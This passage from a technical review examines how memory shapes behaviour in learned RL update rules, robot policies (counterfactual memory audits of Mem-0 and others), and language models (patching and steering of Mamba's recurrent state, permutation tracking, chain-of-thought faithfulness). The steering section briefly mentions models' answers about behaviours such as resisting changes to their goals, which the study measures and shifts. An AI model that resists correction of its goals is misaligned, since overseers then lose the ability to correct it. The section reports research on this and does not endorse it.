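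| Source of the copied state | Free to change | Restored after every update |
|---|---|---|
| Donor with the same reward scale | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Donor with the opposite reward scale | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Random values | 0.68 | 0.44 |

A mismatched state that could not change almost completely prevented learning. It did much more harm than a fixed random state, so the trouble came from what the donor had learned and not just from an unfamiliar state. If the mismatched state was free to change, the rule recovered much of the loss. Luo puts the extra cost of holding a mismatched state fixed at 0.39, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.86. (This figure comes from comparing the conditions run by run before averaging, so subtracting the averages in the table gives a different number.)

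The two columns show how recovery can hide the influence of a memory. With 12 runs per condition, the score of 0.53 has an interval from 0.20 to 0.87, which includes the ordinary run's 0.68. A researcher who copied the state once and checked the final score could reasonably have reported no clear effect of a mismatched donor. Restoring the state after each update reveals a large effect, but this tests a different question, because the state changes during any ordinary run. At a reward scale of 1,000, every condition scored above 0.99, so even a permanently mismatched state did no visible harm.

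The system also stores its past outside the recurrent state. The rule keeps running averages of quantities it computes during training, and when Luo held these fixed, the score at the smallest reward scale fell to almost 0 even with a live recurrent state. The agent's weights and its store of past experience carry history too. In a test where the controls of Catch were reversed halfway through training, Disco103 seemed to adapt much better than DQN, an older learning method. But DQN had been learning from a much larger store of old experience, most of it from before the reversal. When Luo reduced that store to match Disco103's, DQN did slightly better than Disco103.

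Luo also looked for individual directions within the recurrent state that affect learning but found no clear effect in any of eight comparisons, so the evidence for Disco103 concerns the state as a whole. It may not extend far to other learned rules. In OPEN, a second rule with recurrent memory, zeroing the memory had a clear effect in only one of six combinations of game and reward scale.

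## Robots with two possible pasts and one identical present

A transplanted memory can raise an agent's average score, but that increase doesn't show whether the agent used the memory correctly at any particular moment. History-dependent robot tasks allow a stricter test, in which a researcher makes two different pasts lead to exactly the same scene.

In Put Back, one of these tasks, the robot moves a block from one of several pads to the centre of the table, presses a button, and returns the block to its original pad. When the robot has to return the block, all the pads are empty, so the camera image can't show which one is right. *RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies robot tasks by the smallest number of past observations a policy must keep to act optimally. Put Back requires one, the view of the block on its original pad.

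The paper's own policy, Mem-0, stores a vector computed from the first image in a slot called the anchor, and vectors of the most recent images in a sliding window. The policy reads both by attention. Because there is only one anchor, its attention weight is always 1, so the policy simply adds a learned transformation of the first image to its representation of the current one.

Without the anchor, Mem-0's success rate fell from 90 to 35 per cent on Put Back and from 67 to 15 per cent on Swap, where the robot must exchange two blocks. On Cover Blocks, however, the version without the anchor did better, succeeding 92 per cent of the time against 68 per cent with it. Mem-0 splits this task into subtasks and takes a new anchor at the start of each. Chen and colleagues suggest that the anchor then ties the policy to an outdated view of a lid that keeps moving. A stored image can evidently help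 or hinder a robot, but success rates over whole episodes don't show which decisions it affected.

### Scoring each action under both pasts

Zhang and colleagues designed the Counterfactual Memory Audit, which examines a single decision, and applied it to Mem-0 and to the policy that *BridgeVLA++* (2026) introduces. The second policy's memory holds views and a three-dimensional point cloud of the initial scene, the two most recent keyframes (observations from when the policy chose a new target pose), and some earlier keyframes that mark progress.

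The audit begins with two histories that contain only movements from the task. The block might start on the left pad in one and on the right pad in the other. The policy builds its own memory from each history, so neither memory is artificial. The researchers then bring both runs to the same physical state and check that every input outside the memory is exactly equal. They drop any pair that fails this check, without looking at what the policy does next.

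Next they query the frozen policy once with each memory, using the same random seed, and save the two sequences of motor commands, A₀ and A₁. They score each sequence twice, once as if the block had come from the left pad and once as if it had come from the right. These two "worlds" differ only in the scoring rule. The robot faces the same scene in both, and the policy never receives the labels.

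Zhang and colleagues compute four measures from these scores. The first, sensitivity, is the average distance between A₀ and A₁. It has no sign, so it can be large even if both actions carry the block towards the same pad.

Warranted choice concerns the direction of the movement. Y₀(A) is +1 if action A heads for the correct pad in world 0, −1 if it heads for the other one, and 0 if it favours neither clearly. In Put Back, an action counts as a choice only if its progress towards one pad exceeds its progress towards the other by at least 5 per cent of the distance between them. Y₁ is the same score for world 1. Signed faithfulness is the average, over all pairs and seeds, of

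F = ½[Y₀(A₀) + Y₁(A₁)]

A policy that always follows its memory scores 1, and one that always does the opposite scores −1. If the robot goes left whatever its memory contains, it is right in one world and wrong in the other, so F is 0 and half of its choices are correct. F is also 0 if every action is ambiguous. To separate these cases, the audit also reports the shares of correct and ambiguous choices, which determine F:

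F = 2·(share correct) + (share ambiguous) − 1

The third measure, matched-world value, asks how much physical progress the right memory brings. With V₀(A) for the progress that action A makes towards the correct pad in world 0, and V₁(A) for the same in world 1, it is the average of

U = ½[V₀(A₀) − V₀(A₁) + V₁(A₁) − V₁(A₀)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action from each memory brings the block 0.30 closer to the matching pad and 0.10 closer to the other. Then U is ½(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.20. Movement towards both pads cancels out, leaving only the part that depends on having the matching memory.

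Reliability is the strictest measure. A pair is fully reliable only if the policy makes the correct choice with both memories under every random seed. In Put Back, which uses three seeds, this means six correct choices out of six.

### Every action changed, but not every choice

The next table gives Mem-0's results on Put Back and on a late decision in Swap. In Swap, the robot switches the positions of two identical blocks by moving them one at a time among three trays. The audited decision comes just after the robot has lifted a block. The other block is in one of the trays, so two are empty, and the correct one depends on the earlier moves.

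| Measure | Put Back | Later Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Sensitivity | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correct choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| Signed faithfulness, F | 0.529 | 0 |
| Matched-world value, U | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

Changing the memory altered the robot's movements slightly more in Swap than in Put Back, but in Swap it never changed which tray the robot chose. A researcher who measured only the distance between actions would have concluded that Mem-0 uses its memory about equally in both tasks.

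Before the audit, Mem-0 had succeeded in 19 of 20 ordinary Swap episodes. Ordinary episodes may seldom require the tray that Mem-0 ignores here, so a fixed habit would usually be good enough. Zhang and colleagues could not exactly recreate the 24 constructed pairs in ordinary episodes, so it is unclear how often the problem matters in practice. The timing of the test also matters. At an earlier point in Swap, memory changed the actions, but every choice was ambiguous because the robot had not yet begun to move towards a tray.

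The Put Back results look better but are uneven. The formula for F implies that about 7 per cent of the choices were ambiguous and 20 per cent wrong. If each of a pair's six choices had been correct independently with a probability of 0.729, about 10 pairs would have been fully reliable. The actual number was 20, so the errors must cluster. They cluster mostly at one of the four pads. When the block belonged there, the policy chose correctly only 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86.5 to 97.9 per cent for the other three.

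Any pair that includes the bad pad will almost always fail, however well the policy remembers the others, and this changes how to interpret the figure of 20 pairs. Mem-0's memory seems to fail on one pad in particular rather than being unreliable in general. The researchers never moved the pads, so the cause could be the pad's position, the training data or something else associated with that pad.

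Several controls support the audit. A simple controller that receives the correct answer scores F = 1, and replaying one action under both memory labels gives F = U = 0, as it should. Zhang and colleagues also sent the robot along one of two mirror-image detours, which should make no difference to its later choice. It chose correctly 75.3 per cent of the time after one detour and 75.7 per cent after the other.

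Other policies can do better on this kind of test. In *Chameleon*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on tasks such as adding several seasonings in turn, where it has to remember which ones it has already added. At the point of choice, they edited the stored traces while holding fixed the vector the policy uses to query its memory. With its original memory, the policy chose the step that matched the relevant trace 93 per cent of the time. When they swapped in a different trace, its choice matched the new one 87 per cent of the time. Removing the relevant trace lowered the match rate to 40 per cent, while removing irrelevant ones left it at 90 per cent.

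The content of Chameleon's memory thus controlled most of its choices. But an average of 87 per cent doesn't show whether the policy chose correctly for both pasts of the same scene, which Zhang and colleagues' reliability measure does show. On Put Back, the average alone would have hidden the pad with poor results.

### Replacing the memory and letting the robot continue

The audit scores only the first sequence of commands after the shared present. In a normal run, the robot soon takes a new image and queries its memory again, so it may correct a poor first movement or fail to complete a good one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also replaced memories during ordinary Put Back episodes and let the robots continue.

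The researchers replaced the robot's memory with one from a donor episode in which the block belonged on the opposite pad. They chose the moment of replacement by a fixed rule that did not depend on the outcome, and they kept the current input and everything else outside the memory the same. As a control, they rebuilt the memory from the robot's own history, and the robot then completed the task in 48 of 48 runs with BridgeVLA++ and 47 of 48 with Mem-0. In the one failure, the robot headed for the correct pad but mishandled the block. With the donor's memory, success fell to 0 of 48 for each policy, and every run ended in a sustained approach to the donor's pad.

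This is strong evidence that the content of the memory determined the destination. Disruption alone could explain the failures, but not why every robot went to the donor's pad. A separate test of Mem-0 compared donor memories with empty ones. Robots with a donor's memory were 58 percentage points more likely to make their first sustained movement towards the donor's pad when the replacement came early, and 67 points more likely when it came late.

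These results don't contradict the 72.9 per cent from the constructed pairs, because the two tests measure different things. A robot that continues to run reads the replaced memory many times, so one weak or mistaken movement does not necessarily determine where the block ends up. The episodes were also ordinary ones that the policy had produced, whereas the audit brought two histories together at a state the researchers chose.

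The timing of the measurement can even reverse the conclusion. After an early replacement, all of Mem-0's first movements were ambiguous, but in all 24 runs with each kind of history, the robot later committed to the pad specified in its memory. When the replacement came as the robot gripped the block at the centre, 21 of 24 first movements already pointed to that pad. For BridgeVLA++, all 96 choices in the constructed audit were ambiguous, although the actions did change with the memory. That audit alone would have given Zhang and colleagues no sign that this policy uses its memory to choose a pad.

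Replacing the whole bank doesn't show which stored image mattered. For Mem-0, the replacement also includes the counters and the stream of recent observations that go with the bank. A donor's recent images might reveal its destination just as well as its first image does.

### Restoring one stored image

A test on Swap came closer to isolating a single entry. Zhang and colleagues emptied Mem-0's bank in the middle of an episode, let the robot continue for 30 or 90 commands, and then restored either the original anchor or the full bank. The anchor takes up 4,096 bytes. The full bank holds one anchor and 30 recent images, so it takes up 31 times as much, or 126,976 bytes.

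| Condition | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| No disturbance | 26 of 36 |
| Bank emptied, nothing restored | 6 of 36 |
| Bank emptied, anchor restored | 20 of 36 |
| Bank emptied, full bank restored | 20 of 36 |

Restoring the anchor turned 15 failures into successes and one success into a failure, a net gain of 38.9 percentage points in the success rate. The researchers counted all 36 episodes, including four that never reached the point of restoration.

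After its bank is emptied, Mem-0 immediately stores new observations, and the first becomes the new anchor. This anchor is an image from the middle of the episode, whereas the original showed the starting arrangement. The low score of 6 out of 36 therefore reflects both the loss of the original anchor and the use of a wrong one.

The refilling also explains why the last two rows of the table agree. By the time the memory was restored, 30 fresh images had filled the sliding window, and the emptied bank differed from the full one only in its anchor. Restoring the anchor alone therefore produced the same bank as restoring everything and, in the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues ran, identical movements afterwards. The experiment shows that the original anchor accounts for the whole benefit of restoring the memory at that point, as we would expect in a task that needs a single past observation.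 The equal scores are not evidence that Mem-0 could manage without recent images.

In 26 episodes, neither kind of restoration brought back success, probably because the robot had already acted on the wrong memory and a restored image can't return a misplaced block. An earlier test on 24 other Swap episodes fits this explanation. The researchers rebuilt the memory at the next query after emptying the bank, and the robots recovered all 12 successes that had been lost.

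These results show that Mem-0 needs its anchor to complete Swap, but its memory did not affect which tray it chose in the Swap audit's 24 constructed pairs. A policy can therefore depend on memory to complete a task without using it at a decision where it should matter.

### The same test on a physical robot

Zhang and colleagues retrained Mem-0 for a real robot with two arms and repeated the crossing on it. They tested Put Back and a second task, Repick, in which the right object to pick depends on an event the robot saw earlier. Each task had eight pairs of histories and 32 runs.

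| Result | Put Back | Repick |
|---|---|---|
| Correct target | 6 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Wrong target | 6 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| No clear selection | 19 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| Full success | 4 of 32 | 5 of 32 |
| Pairs correct in every run | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

One further run in each task fit none of the first three categories. In Put Back, the robot completed nine manipulations, but five ended at the wrong target. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the same gap they found in simulation between acting on memory and being guided by it.

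The evidence is much weaker here. When the robot selected a target in Put Back, it was right exactly half the time, no better than a robot with no useful memory. Changing the random seed moved the joints almost nine times as far as swapping the memory did (0.0674 radians compared with 0.0076). When a run was repeated from the same recorded beginning, the robot did not reliably move in the same direction. The labels also came from the operators, who knew the conditions or at least were not independent of the experiment.

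The policy probably performed the task too poorly for us to learn much about its memory. In Chen and colleagues' own physical trials, Mem-0 succeeded at Put Back in only 17.5 per cent of 40 attempts, and they attribute most failures across their three tasks to imprecise handling of the blocks. Guo and colleagues deal with this problem by scoring manipulation and choice separately. On three real-robot tasks, Chameleon carried out a valid manipulation 86.1 per cent of the time and chose the correct target in 80.8 per cent of those cases. The corresponding figures for a standard imitation policy were 67.6 and 22.5 per cent, so its main weakness on these tasks was choosing the target.

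### When the previous frame resembles the present one

Many robot policies keep only the last frame or two, and no image from the start of the task. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) examined whether such policies use this short history. They mainly studied Octo-Small, a 27-million-parameter transformer that receives the current camera frame and the previous one. They compared it with a larger version, Octo-Base, and with CronusVLA, which summarises each past frame in a single vector. They tested the models on 250 pairs of consecutive frames from a public collection of robot demonstrations. The models proposed actions but never carried them out.

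Liao and Cao first trained linear probes to reconstruct the previous frame from Octo's internal vectors for that frame. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The best probe reached about 0.4. But two consecutive frames look much alike, so a probe could score well by reading features that the current frame also shows. To remove these, Liao and Cao predicted the previous frame from the current one and asked the probe to reconstruct only what was left over:

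unique score = R² for (previous frame − its prediction from the current frame)

Across 81 versions of the probe, the highest unique score was 0.019. It was 0.015 for Octo-Base and −0.011 for CronusVLA. Liao and Cao conclude that the stored history is a redundant copy of the present.

That conclusion depends on how much the probe can detect. At Octo's first layer, the history vectors come directly from the previous frame, so they must contain it, yet the probe scored only 0.02 there. The best probes read only the average and maximum over all positions in the image, which discards most of the layout. A probe that misses a frame known to be there could also miss the smaller part unique to that frame. The low scores are reasonable evidence that these vectors contain no obvious summary of what changed between frames, but they don't show that the information is absent.

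To test what the policy uses, Liao and Cao replaced the history vectors at one layer with those from another episode and measured how far the proposed action moved. Because Octo builds each action from random noise, they also replaced each history with itself. This self-swap should have no effect, and whatever movement it produces is noise, which they subtracted:

corrected effect = shift with a donor's history − shift with the model's own history

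In the calibration run, a donor's history shifted the action by 0.666 at the first layer and 0.162 at the last. Self-swaps, which measure the noise, shifted it by 0.151 and 0.158, so the corrected effects were 0.515 and 0.004. Without the correction, the last layer would have seemed to matter a good deal.

The subtraction probably makes small effects look too small. If the real shift and the noise point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add, rather than the lengths themselves. The effect at the last layer would then be about √(0.162² − 0.158²), or 0.036. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by giving both queries the same seed, so the noise largely cancels before they compare the actions.

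Liao and Cao ran the replacement with the normal current frame and again with that frame completely black. The table gives the corrected effects in Octo-Small for 200 pairs.

| Layer | Normal current frame | Black current frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.361 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 0.054 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 | −0.005 |
| 8 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
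| 11 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

History mattered more when the current frame was black, but this difference disappeared by layer 6. Milder damage, such as blurring the frame or covering part of it, did not significantly change the effect of history at layer 4. In a second test, Liao and Cao left the history in place but stopped the part of the network that produces the action from attending to it. The extra effect of a black frame again fell sharply at layer 6, though a small part remained.

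The paper concludes from this that Octo uses history only as a fallback, when the current frame is unavailable. The first column of numbers doesn't support a claim that strong. Replacing the history at layer 0 shifted the action by 0.356 even with a normal frame, and blacking out the frame increased this shift by about a third. Octo relies more on history when the frame is blacked out, but it also uses history when the frame is normal.

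The decline after layer 4 could also occur because other positions have already copied the relevant information from the history vectors by the middle of the network, as with the T-maze agent's cue cell. Octo stops drawing on the history vectors at roughly layer 6, but the information it has already taken from them may still affect the action.

CronusVLA, by contrast, relied less on its history when the current frame was black. Replacing the history had a corrected effect of 0.0498 with a normal frame and 0.0357 with a black one. A donor's history also pulled CronusVLA's actions towards the donor's action more strongly than a random replacement did. This pull was weaker in Octo but still present, so Liao and Cao's description of Octo's history pathway as "content-blind" is too strong.

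One of their reasons for that description is that restoring Octo's own history during a blackout did not repair its action. But the blackout affected only the current frame, and the model still had the previous one intact, so restoring that history could hardly have helped.

### Why the two studies found such different memories

Memory determined where every robot took its block in the Mem-0 study, but in the Octo study it seemed to hold almost no information of its own. Much of the difference comes from what the policies store. Mem-0's anchor may show an arrangement that disappeared hundreds of commands ago, while Octo's history goes back only one frame. Octo could not solve Put Back by remembering the original pad, because the starting view of that pad would have left its two-frame window long before it had to return the block.

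The two studies also differ in their tasks. Zhang and colleagues selected moments when the current input could not reveal the answer. Liao and Cao used ordinary demonstrations, in which the current frame usually shows what to do next, so training on them does little to make a policy store anything else. Blacking out the frame makes history necessary, but such situations are rare in their data. A search of their 250 pairs found at most three frames in which something had naturally blocked the view.

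The studies also measured different things. Liao and Cao's corrected effect measures a form of sensitivity, and Swap shows that an action can shift clearly without changing the choice. They ran one test of choice on Octo, using pairs of scenes whose current frames were clear but ambiguous. Giving Octo the history from the other scene in the pair did not switch its action to that scene's branch, and an unrelated history moved the action just as much. This result supports "content-blind" better than the blackout test does. For CronusVLA, they measured only whether the action moved towards the donor's.

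*ReRead* (Su, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) connects the two lines of work using Fast-WAM, a policy that normally discards its key and value vectors after each decision, even though they contain useful information about the past. Su and colleagues kept the vectors from the two previous decisions and trained a separate network, the corrector, to read them and adjust Fast-WAM's next action. They left Fast-WAM frozen.

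The test task was to pick up a bottle, put it back in the same place, and withdraw the arm. The scene looks much the same just before the grasp and just after the release, but the arm should move in opposite directions. In simulation, Fast-WAM alone succeeded in 2 per cent of episodes, compared with 50 per cent with the corrector. On a real robot, the figures were 0 and 36 per cent.

To check that the corrector used the past, Su and colleagues kept the current input and Fast-WAM's proposed action fixed and replaced only the two older caches. They scored the corrected action on a scale where 0 is the right movement for the current phase and 1 is the right movement for the other phase. Caches from the opposite phase moved the action 0.33 further toward 1 than caches from the same phase did, and the shift was positive in all seven scenes. Same-phase caches from other runs did no harm, so using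 another run's memory was not in itself the problem.

Almost all of the shift came from the vectors that Fast-WAM had computed while generating its earlier actions. Replacing only those vectors gave a shift of 0.31, while replacing only the vectors for the earlier images gave a shift close to zero. Liao and Cao's probes tested for the previous image, so they would have missed a record of what the robot had been about to do.

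Su and colleagues trained the corrector to read these caches, so the result is evidence about what the caches contain, not about how Fast-WAM acts by itself. The shift of 0.33 was also well short of a complete change of direction, and the test covered only 14 decisions. But each possible past had a correct action, and the older caches moved the corrected action in the direction their content implied. In Liao and Cao's test of ambiguous scenes, swapped histories did not have this effect on Octo's actions.

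## Tracing facts and changing states across tokens in language models

Researchers can make much smaller replacements in a language model than in the robot studies, which mostly replaced whole memories or whole stored images. The model computes a residual-stream vector for every token at every layer, so the vectors form a grid of layers by tokens. Patching by layer and token position means copying the vector at one point in this grid from a run on one prompt into a run on another, then letting the model recompute everything that depends on it. Repeating this for every point shows where the difference between the two prompts affects the answer.

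In a recurrent language model such as Mamba, this differs from overwriting the recurrent state, which each layer passes from one token to the next. Suppose a layer's state is a single number that halves at every step and then adds the new input.

| Run | State after token 1 | After token 2 | After token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, inputs 8, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Donor, inputs 2, 6, 4 | 2 | 7 | 7.5 |
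| Recipient with the donor's input at token 2 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Recipient with the donor's state after token 2 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |

Replacing the input at token 2 leaves the first token's contribution in place, so the state takes a value that neither run produced. Replacing the state removes everything this layer had stored, and from then on the layer continues exactly as in the donor run. The input edit is a patch to the residual stream, so it also changes the input of every layer above it, while overwriting one layer's state leaves the other layers' states alone.

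### Where Mamba recalls a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) made an early attempt to apply patching methods from transformer research to Mamba. They gave Mamba-2.8b a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", which it completes with "basketball". In the corrupted run, they replaced the name with Pelé, which changed the answer to "soccer". They then restored one residual vector at a time from the clean run. They scored each patch with the same normalised effect as in the T-maze example, using the probability of the original answer in place of the left-minus-right score.

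Averaged over 400 facts, the patches had a strong effect in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the late layers, where a strong effect is almost guaranteed because a patch replaces nearly the whole computation. The other, more informative place was the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers. At that token, the model has processed the full name and can retrieve facts about the person. Earlier studies had found the same two places in GPT models.

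In Pythia-2.8b, a transformer similar in size to Mamba, the feed-forward layers had strong effects at the subject's name but not at the end of the prompt. No component of Mamba specialised in this way. The output of Mamba's state-space component mattered only at the end of the prompt, much like attention in the GPT models.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also wanted to know when the fact moves from the name to the end of the prompt. In a transformer, they could have blocked attention between two chosen tokens, but Mamba has no attention. Instead, in ten layers at a time, they replaced what a token fed into the convolution and the state with an average value, so that later tokens could receive nothing specific from it.

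Blocking the subject's tokens hurt recall in the early layers, where the model has to assemble names that span several tokens, and again around layers 43 to 48. The second range agrees with the patching results, in which restoring the vector at the last prompt token made almost no difference up to layer 46 but restored nearly the whole answer after that. The fact therefore seems to reach the end of the prompt at about that depth. The experiment doesn't show whether it goes there directly, because the block also cut off every token in between.

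### Patching Mamba's recurrent state

Unlike those experiments, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) overwrote the recurrent state itself. It used a smaller model, Mamba-370m, which has 48 layers. The task uses sentences such as "Anna, Ben and Clara went to the park. Clara and Anna gave a book to", where the next word should be "Ben". The model has to remember three names and pick the one that has not been repeated, which it does about 96 per cent of the time.

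The researchers changed one name so that the right answer changed, then copied values from this corrupted run into the clean one. This tested necessity, whereas Sen Sharma and colleagues had tested sufficiency. Patches to the layers' inputs had the largest effects in layers 0 and 39. To find out which layers move information between tokens, the researchers corrupted what every layer received from the convolution and the state, then restored one layer at a time until the model could do the task again. They had to restore layer 39 in every case but layer 0 in only 18 per cent of cases, so layer 0 mostly processes each token on its own.

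Patching layer 39's recurrent state at any token from the one after the altered name to the end of the prompt changed the answer. Patching it at the name itself had no effect, because the layer's convolution shifts each name forward by one token before the state stores it. For that one step, the name is in the convolution's window of recent inputs.

This is good evidence that layer 39 carries the names across the sentence in its recurrent state, but the layer's output matters almost only at the last token. In a reduced version of the model that kept only the most important connections, cutting all of layer 39's outputs at other tokens lowered accuracy only from 85.2 to 83.8 per cent.

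Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also write a different name into this memory. For each name, they averaged what layer 39 feeds into its state-space component one token after the name appears. To swap names, they subtracted the current name's average and added another's. The model then preferred the new name to the old one in more than 95 per cent of cases. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much less well in the second sentence, where names appear for the second time. The model may therefore store a repeated name differently, which would help it find the name that appears only once.

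They conclude that the state-space component stores names linearly, as directions that one can add and subtract. The edit is less direct evidence for this than the state patches would be, because it changes the component's input. That input also controls Mamba's gating, so an edit that is linear in the input may not be linear in the state.

### Steering through the state

Replacing a name changes one item in memory. A steering vector can try to change something broader, such as the language of a whole reply. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, compared steering through the residual stream with what they call state steering in two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV-v5. They ran each model on pairs of prompts, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite, and took the average difference:

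steering vector = average state with the behaviour − average state without it

They computed the residual-stream vector in the same way. Both kinds of steering shifted the models' answers to multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as resisting changes to their goals. Using both at once usually had a slightly larger effect than using one, but a smaller effect than the two added together. Paulo and colleagues suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state, as we would expect, since each layer updates its state from the residual stream. The sizes of the effects are less reliable, because the researchers chose the best layer separately for each steering strength.

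They also asked RWKV-v5 for a story about dogs. They changed the state only once, just before the reply began, whereas residual-stream steering normally adds its vector at every token. With a vector made from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English", the model told the story in French. Another vector, made from a contrast between hate and love, produced a story about sullen, unfriendly dogs.

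A single edit evidently influenced the reply, but these examples don't show how long the edit lasted in the state, because once the model has written a few words of French, those words also make it more likely to continue in French. To separate the two influences, a researcher could remove the added vector after the first sentence, or give an unsteered model the same French opening.

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to improve a model's general performance. They identified layer 20 of Mamba-130M as a bottleneck, where they believe too much information passes through too few parameters. They looked for activations in that layer that vary strongly with Δ, the quantity that controls how much a new input changes the state. They multiplied 435 of these by 5 and another 155 by 2. Similar interventions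 on seven state-space models raised scores on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27 per cent.

This result warrants caution. The 590 amplified activations make up more than three quarters of the 768 in the layer, so the intervention is not very selective. The paper also reports an average gain of 23.32 per cent for Mamba, which is higher than the largest gain it gives, 17.5 per cent on the instruction-following test IFEval. In a separate comparison on IFEval, Mamba scored 72.5 per cent both with and without steering at layer 20, and steering the neighbouring layers lowered its score. Even a reliable gain would not show what the memory contains, because multiplying an activation adds no information from a different history.

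### Tracking objects as they change places

In some tasks, every new token changes what the model should remember, whereas a name or a fact stays the same once the model has read it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to give the current order of three or five objects after each rearrangement in a sequence of 100. In theory, a system that can track five objects this way can simulate any finite automaton.

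Suppose the objects start in the order ABC, and "rotate" means that each moves one place to the right, with the last going to the front.

| Action | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two | BAC |
| Rotate | CBA |
| Swap the last two | CAB |
| Rotate | BCA |

A person would probably update the order after every action. A transformer that worked this way would need roughly one layer per action, for the same reason as with a running count. Most of the models in the study had 12 layers, far too few for 100 actions.

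They could instead combine actions in groups. The first two actions together swap the first and last objects, and the last two together swap the first two objects. Applied to ABC, these give CBA and then BCA, as before. In the associative algorithm, each position holds the combined effect of the latest 2 actions after one layer, the latest 4 after two, and the latest 2^l after l, so seven layers are enough for 100 actions. The model then carries forward mostly the effect of a stretch of actions, which it can apply to any starting order.

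Li and colleagues looked for this pattern with prefix patching. They changed only the first action, ran the corrupted sequence, and at one layer restored the clean vectors for every token up to a chosen position. In the example, the corrupted run might begin by swapping the last two objects, which leads to ABC instead of BCA. If the model uses the associative algorithm, restoring the first token is enough before the first layer. After one layer, the second position combines the wrong first action with the second action, so the researcher has to restore two tokens. After two layers, the error has reached the last position, so all four tokens need restoring. With eight actions, the required prefix doubles with each layer, from 1 token to 8.

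The other algorithm, called parity-associative, first works out the parity of the final order, meaning whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce. A rotation is equivalent to two swaps, so it leaves the parity unchanged. The early layers compute this parity at every position in parallel, which leaves three of the six possible orders. The model then narrows these down by combining actions in groups, as in the associative algorithm.

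The two algorithms react differently to a patch, depending on how the researcher corrupts the first action. In the next table, the researcher restores the first two tokens after the first layer. In this simplified example, the second algorithm has finished computing parity by then and otherwise tracks which object is last.

| First action in the corrupted run | Corrupted result | Associative, after the patch | Parity-associative, after the patch |
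|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the last two (same parity) | ABC | BCA | BCA |
| Change nothing (opposite parity) | ACB | BCA | CBA |

In the bottom row, the last position has already stored the wrong parity, and restoring earlier tokens can't change it. The patch still restores the rest of the information, so the model should get the last object right but swap the other two. The trained models fell into two groups that matched these predictions. In one group, patches in the middle layers led specifically to orders with the wrong parity. Parity was available at about layers 3 to 5.

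Attention patterns support the same division. Li and colleagues scored each attention head, one of the parallel attention units within a layer, by how often it attended significantly more to odd actions than to even ones. In models tested on three objects, the highest score was 90.1 per cent in the parity group and 3.3 per cent in the other, compared with 83.6 and 5.9 per cent for five objects.

Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on ordinary text and the parity-associative algorithm if they had not. First training a model to predict parity made it more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm.

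The groups also differed in their errors on long sequences. Both handled sequences of about the training length, but on longer ones the parity group continued to get the parity right after it could no longer get the exact order right, while the associative group began to fail at both at the same length. Li and colleagues used these error patterns to classify models in their later experiments. An input test could therefore separate the groups without patching once the researchers knew which errors to look for, and patching helped to explain the errors. They caution that a matching pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm, since a different mechanism could produce the same pattern.

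### When the steps are written down

The permutation models had to do all their work internally. Many language models instead write out intermediate steps before answering, called chain-of-thought reasoning, and can then read those steps back. The final answer may come from the written steps or from something the model had already worked out while reading the question.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave language models small arithmetic problems. One type of question gives A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, then asks for A. The model copies the two equations and continues with B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5 and A = 6. In Qwen2.5-7B, linear probes on the model's activations during the question identified B with at most 50.5 per cent accuracy and A with at most 17.9 per cent. Once the model had started writing, accuracy for both rose to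 at least 97 per cent.

In the patching experiments, the researchers also ran the model on a second problem with different numbers. They copied internal vectors from that run into the first, one equation and four layers at a time, and checked whether the next number changed to the one from the second problem. They kept the text before that number fixed, so a patch could not change the answer by first changing the written steps.

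Patching the question had little effect on the final answer, while patching the later written steps often changed it. The intermediate results show more precisely what the model uses:

| Number the model is about to write | Patch with a clear effect | Patch with almost no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in "B = 5" | written copy of B = 2 + 3 | B = 2 + 3 in the question |
| 5 in "A = 1 + 5" | written result B = 5 | both versions of B = 2 + 3 |

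The model apparently does the addition when it first needs the result, using the equation it has just copied. Later it uses the result without repeating the addition. The other Qwen models mostly behaved the same way, but models from other families depended weakly on the question when they wrote "B = 5".

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning faithfully reflects how these models reach their answers. The evidence is strong that the answer depends on vectors at the written steps, but weaker that those vectors hold anything beyond the written digits. When the researchers replace the vectors at a written 5 with vectors from a run where the text had a 6, the new vectors include the identity of the token 6. In the lowest layers, this is nearly the same as changing the digit. They acknowledge that hidden vectors mix several kinds of information, including features of the text itself.

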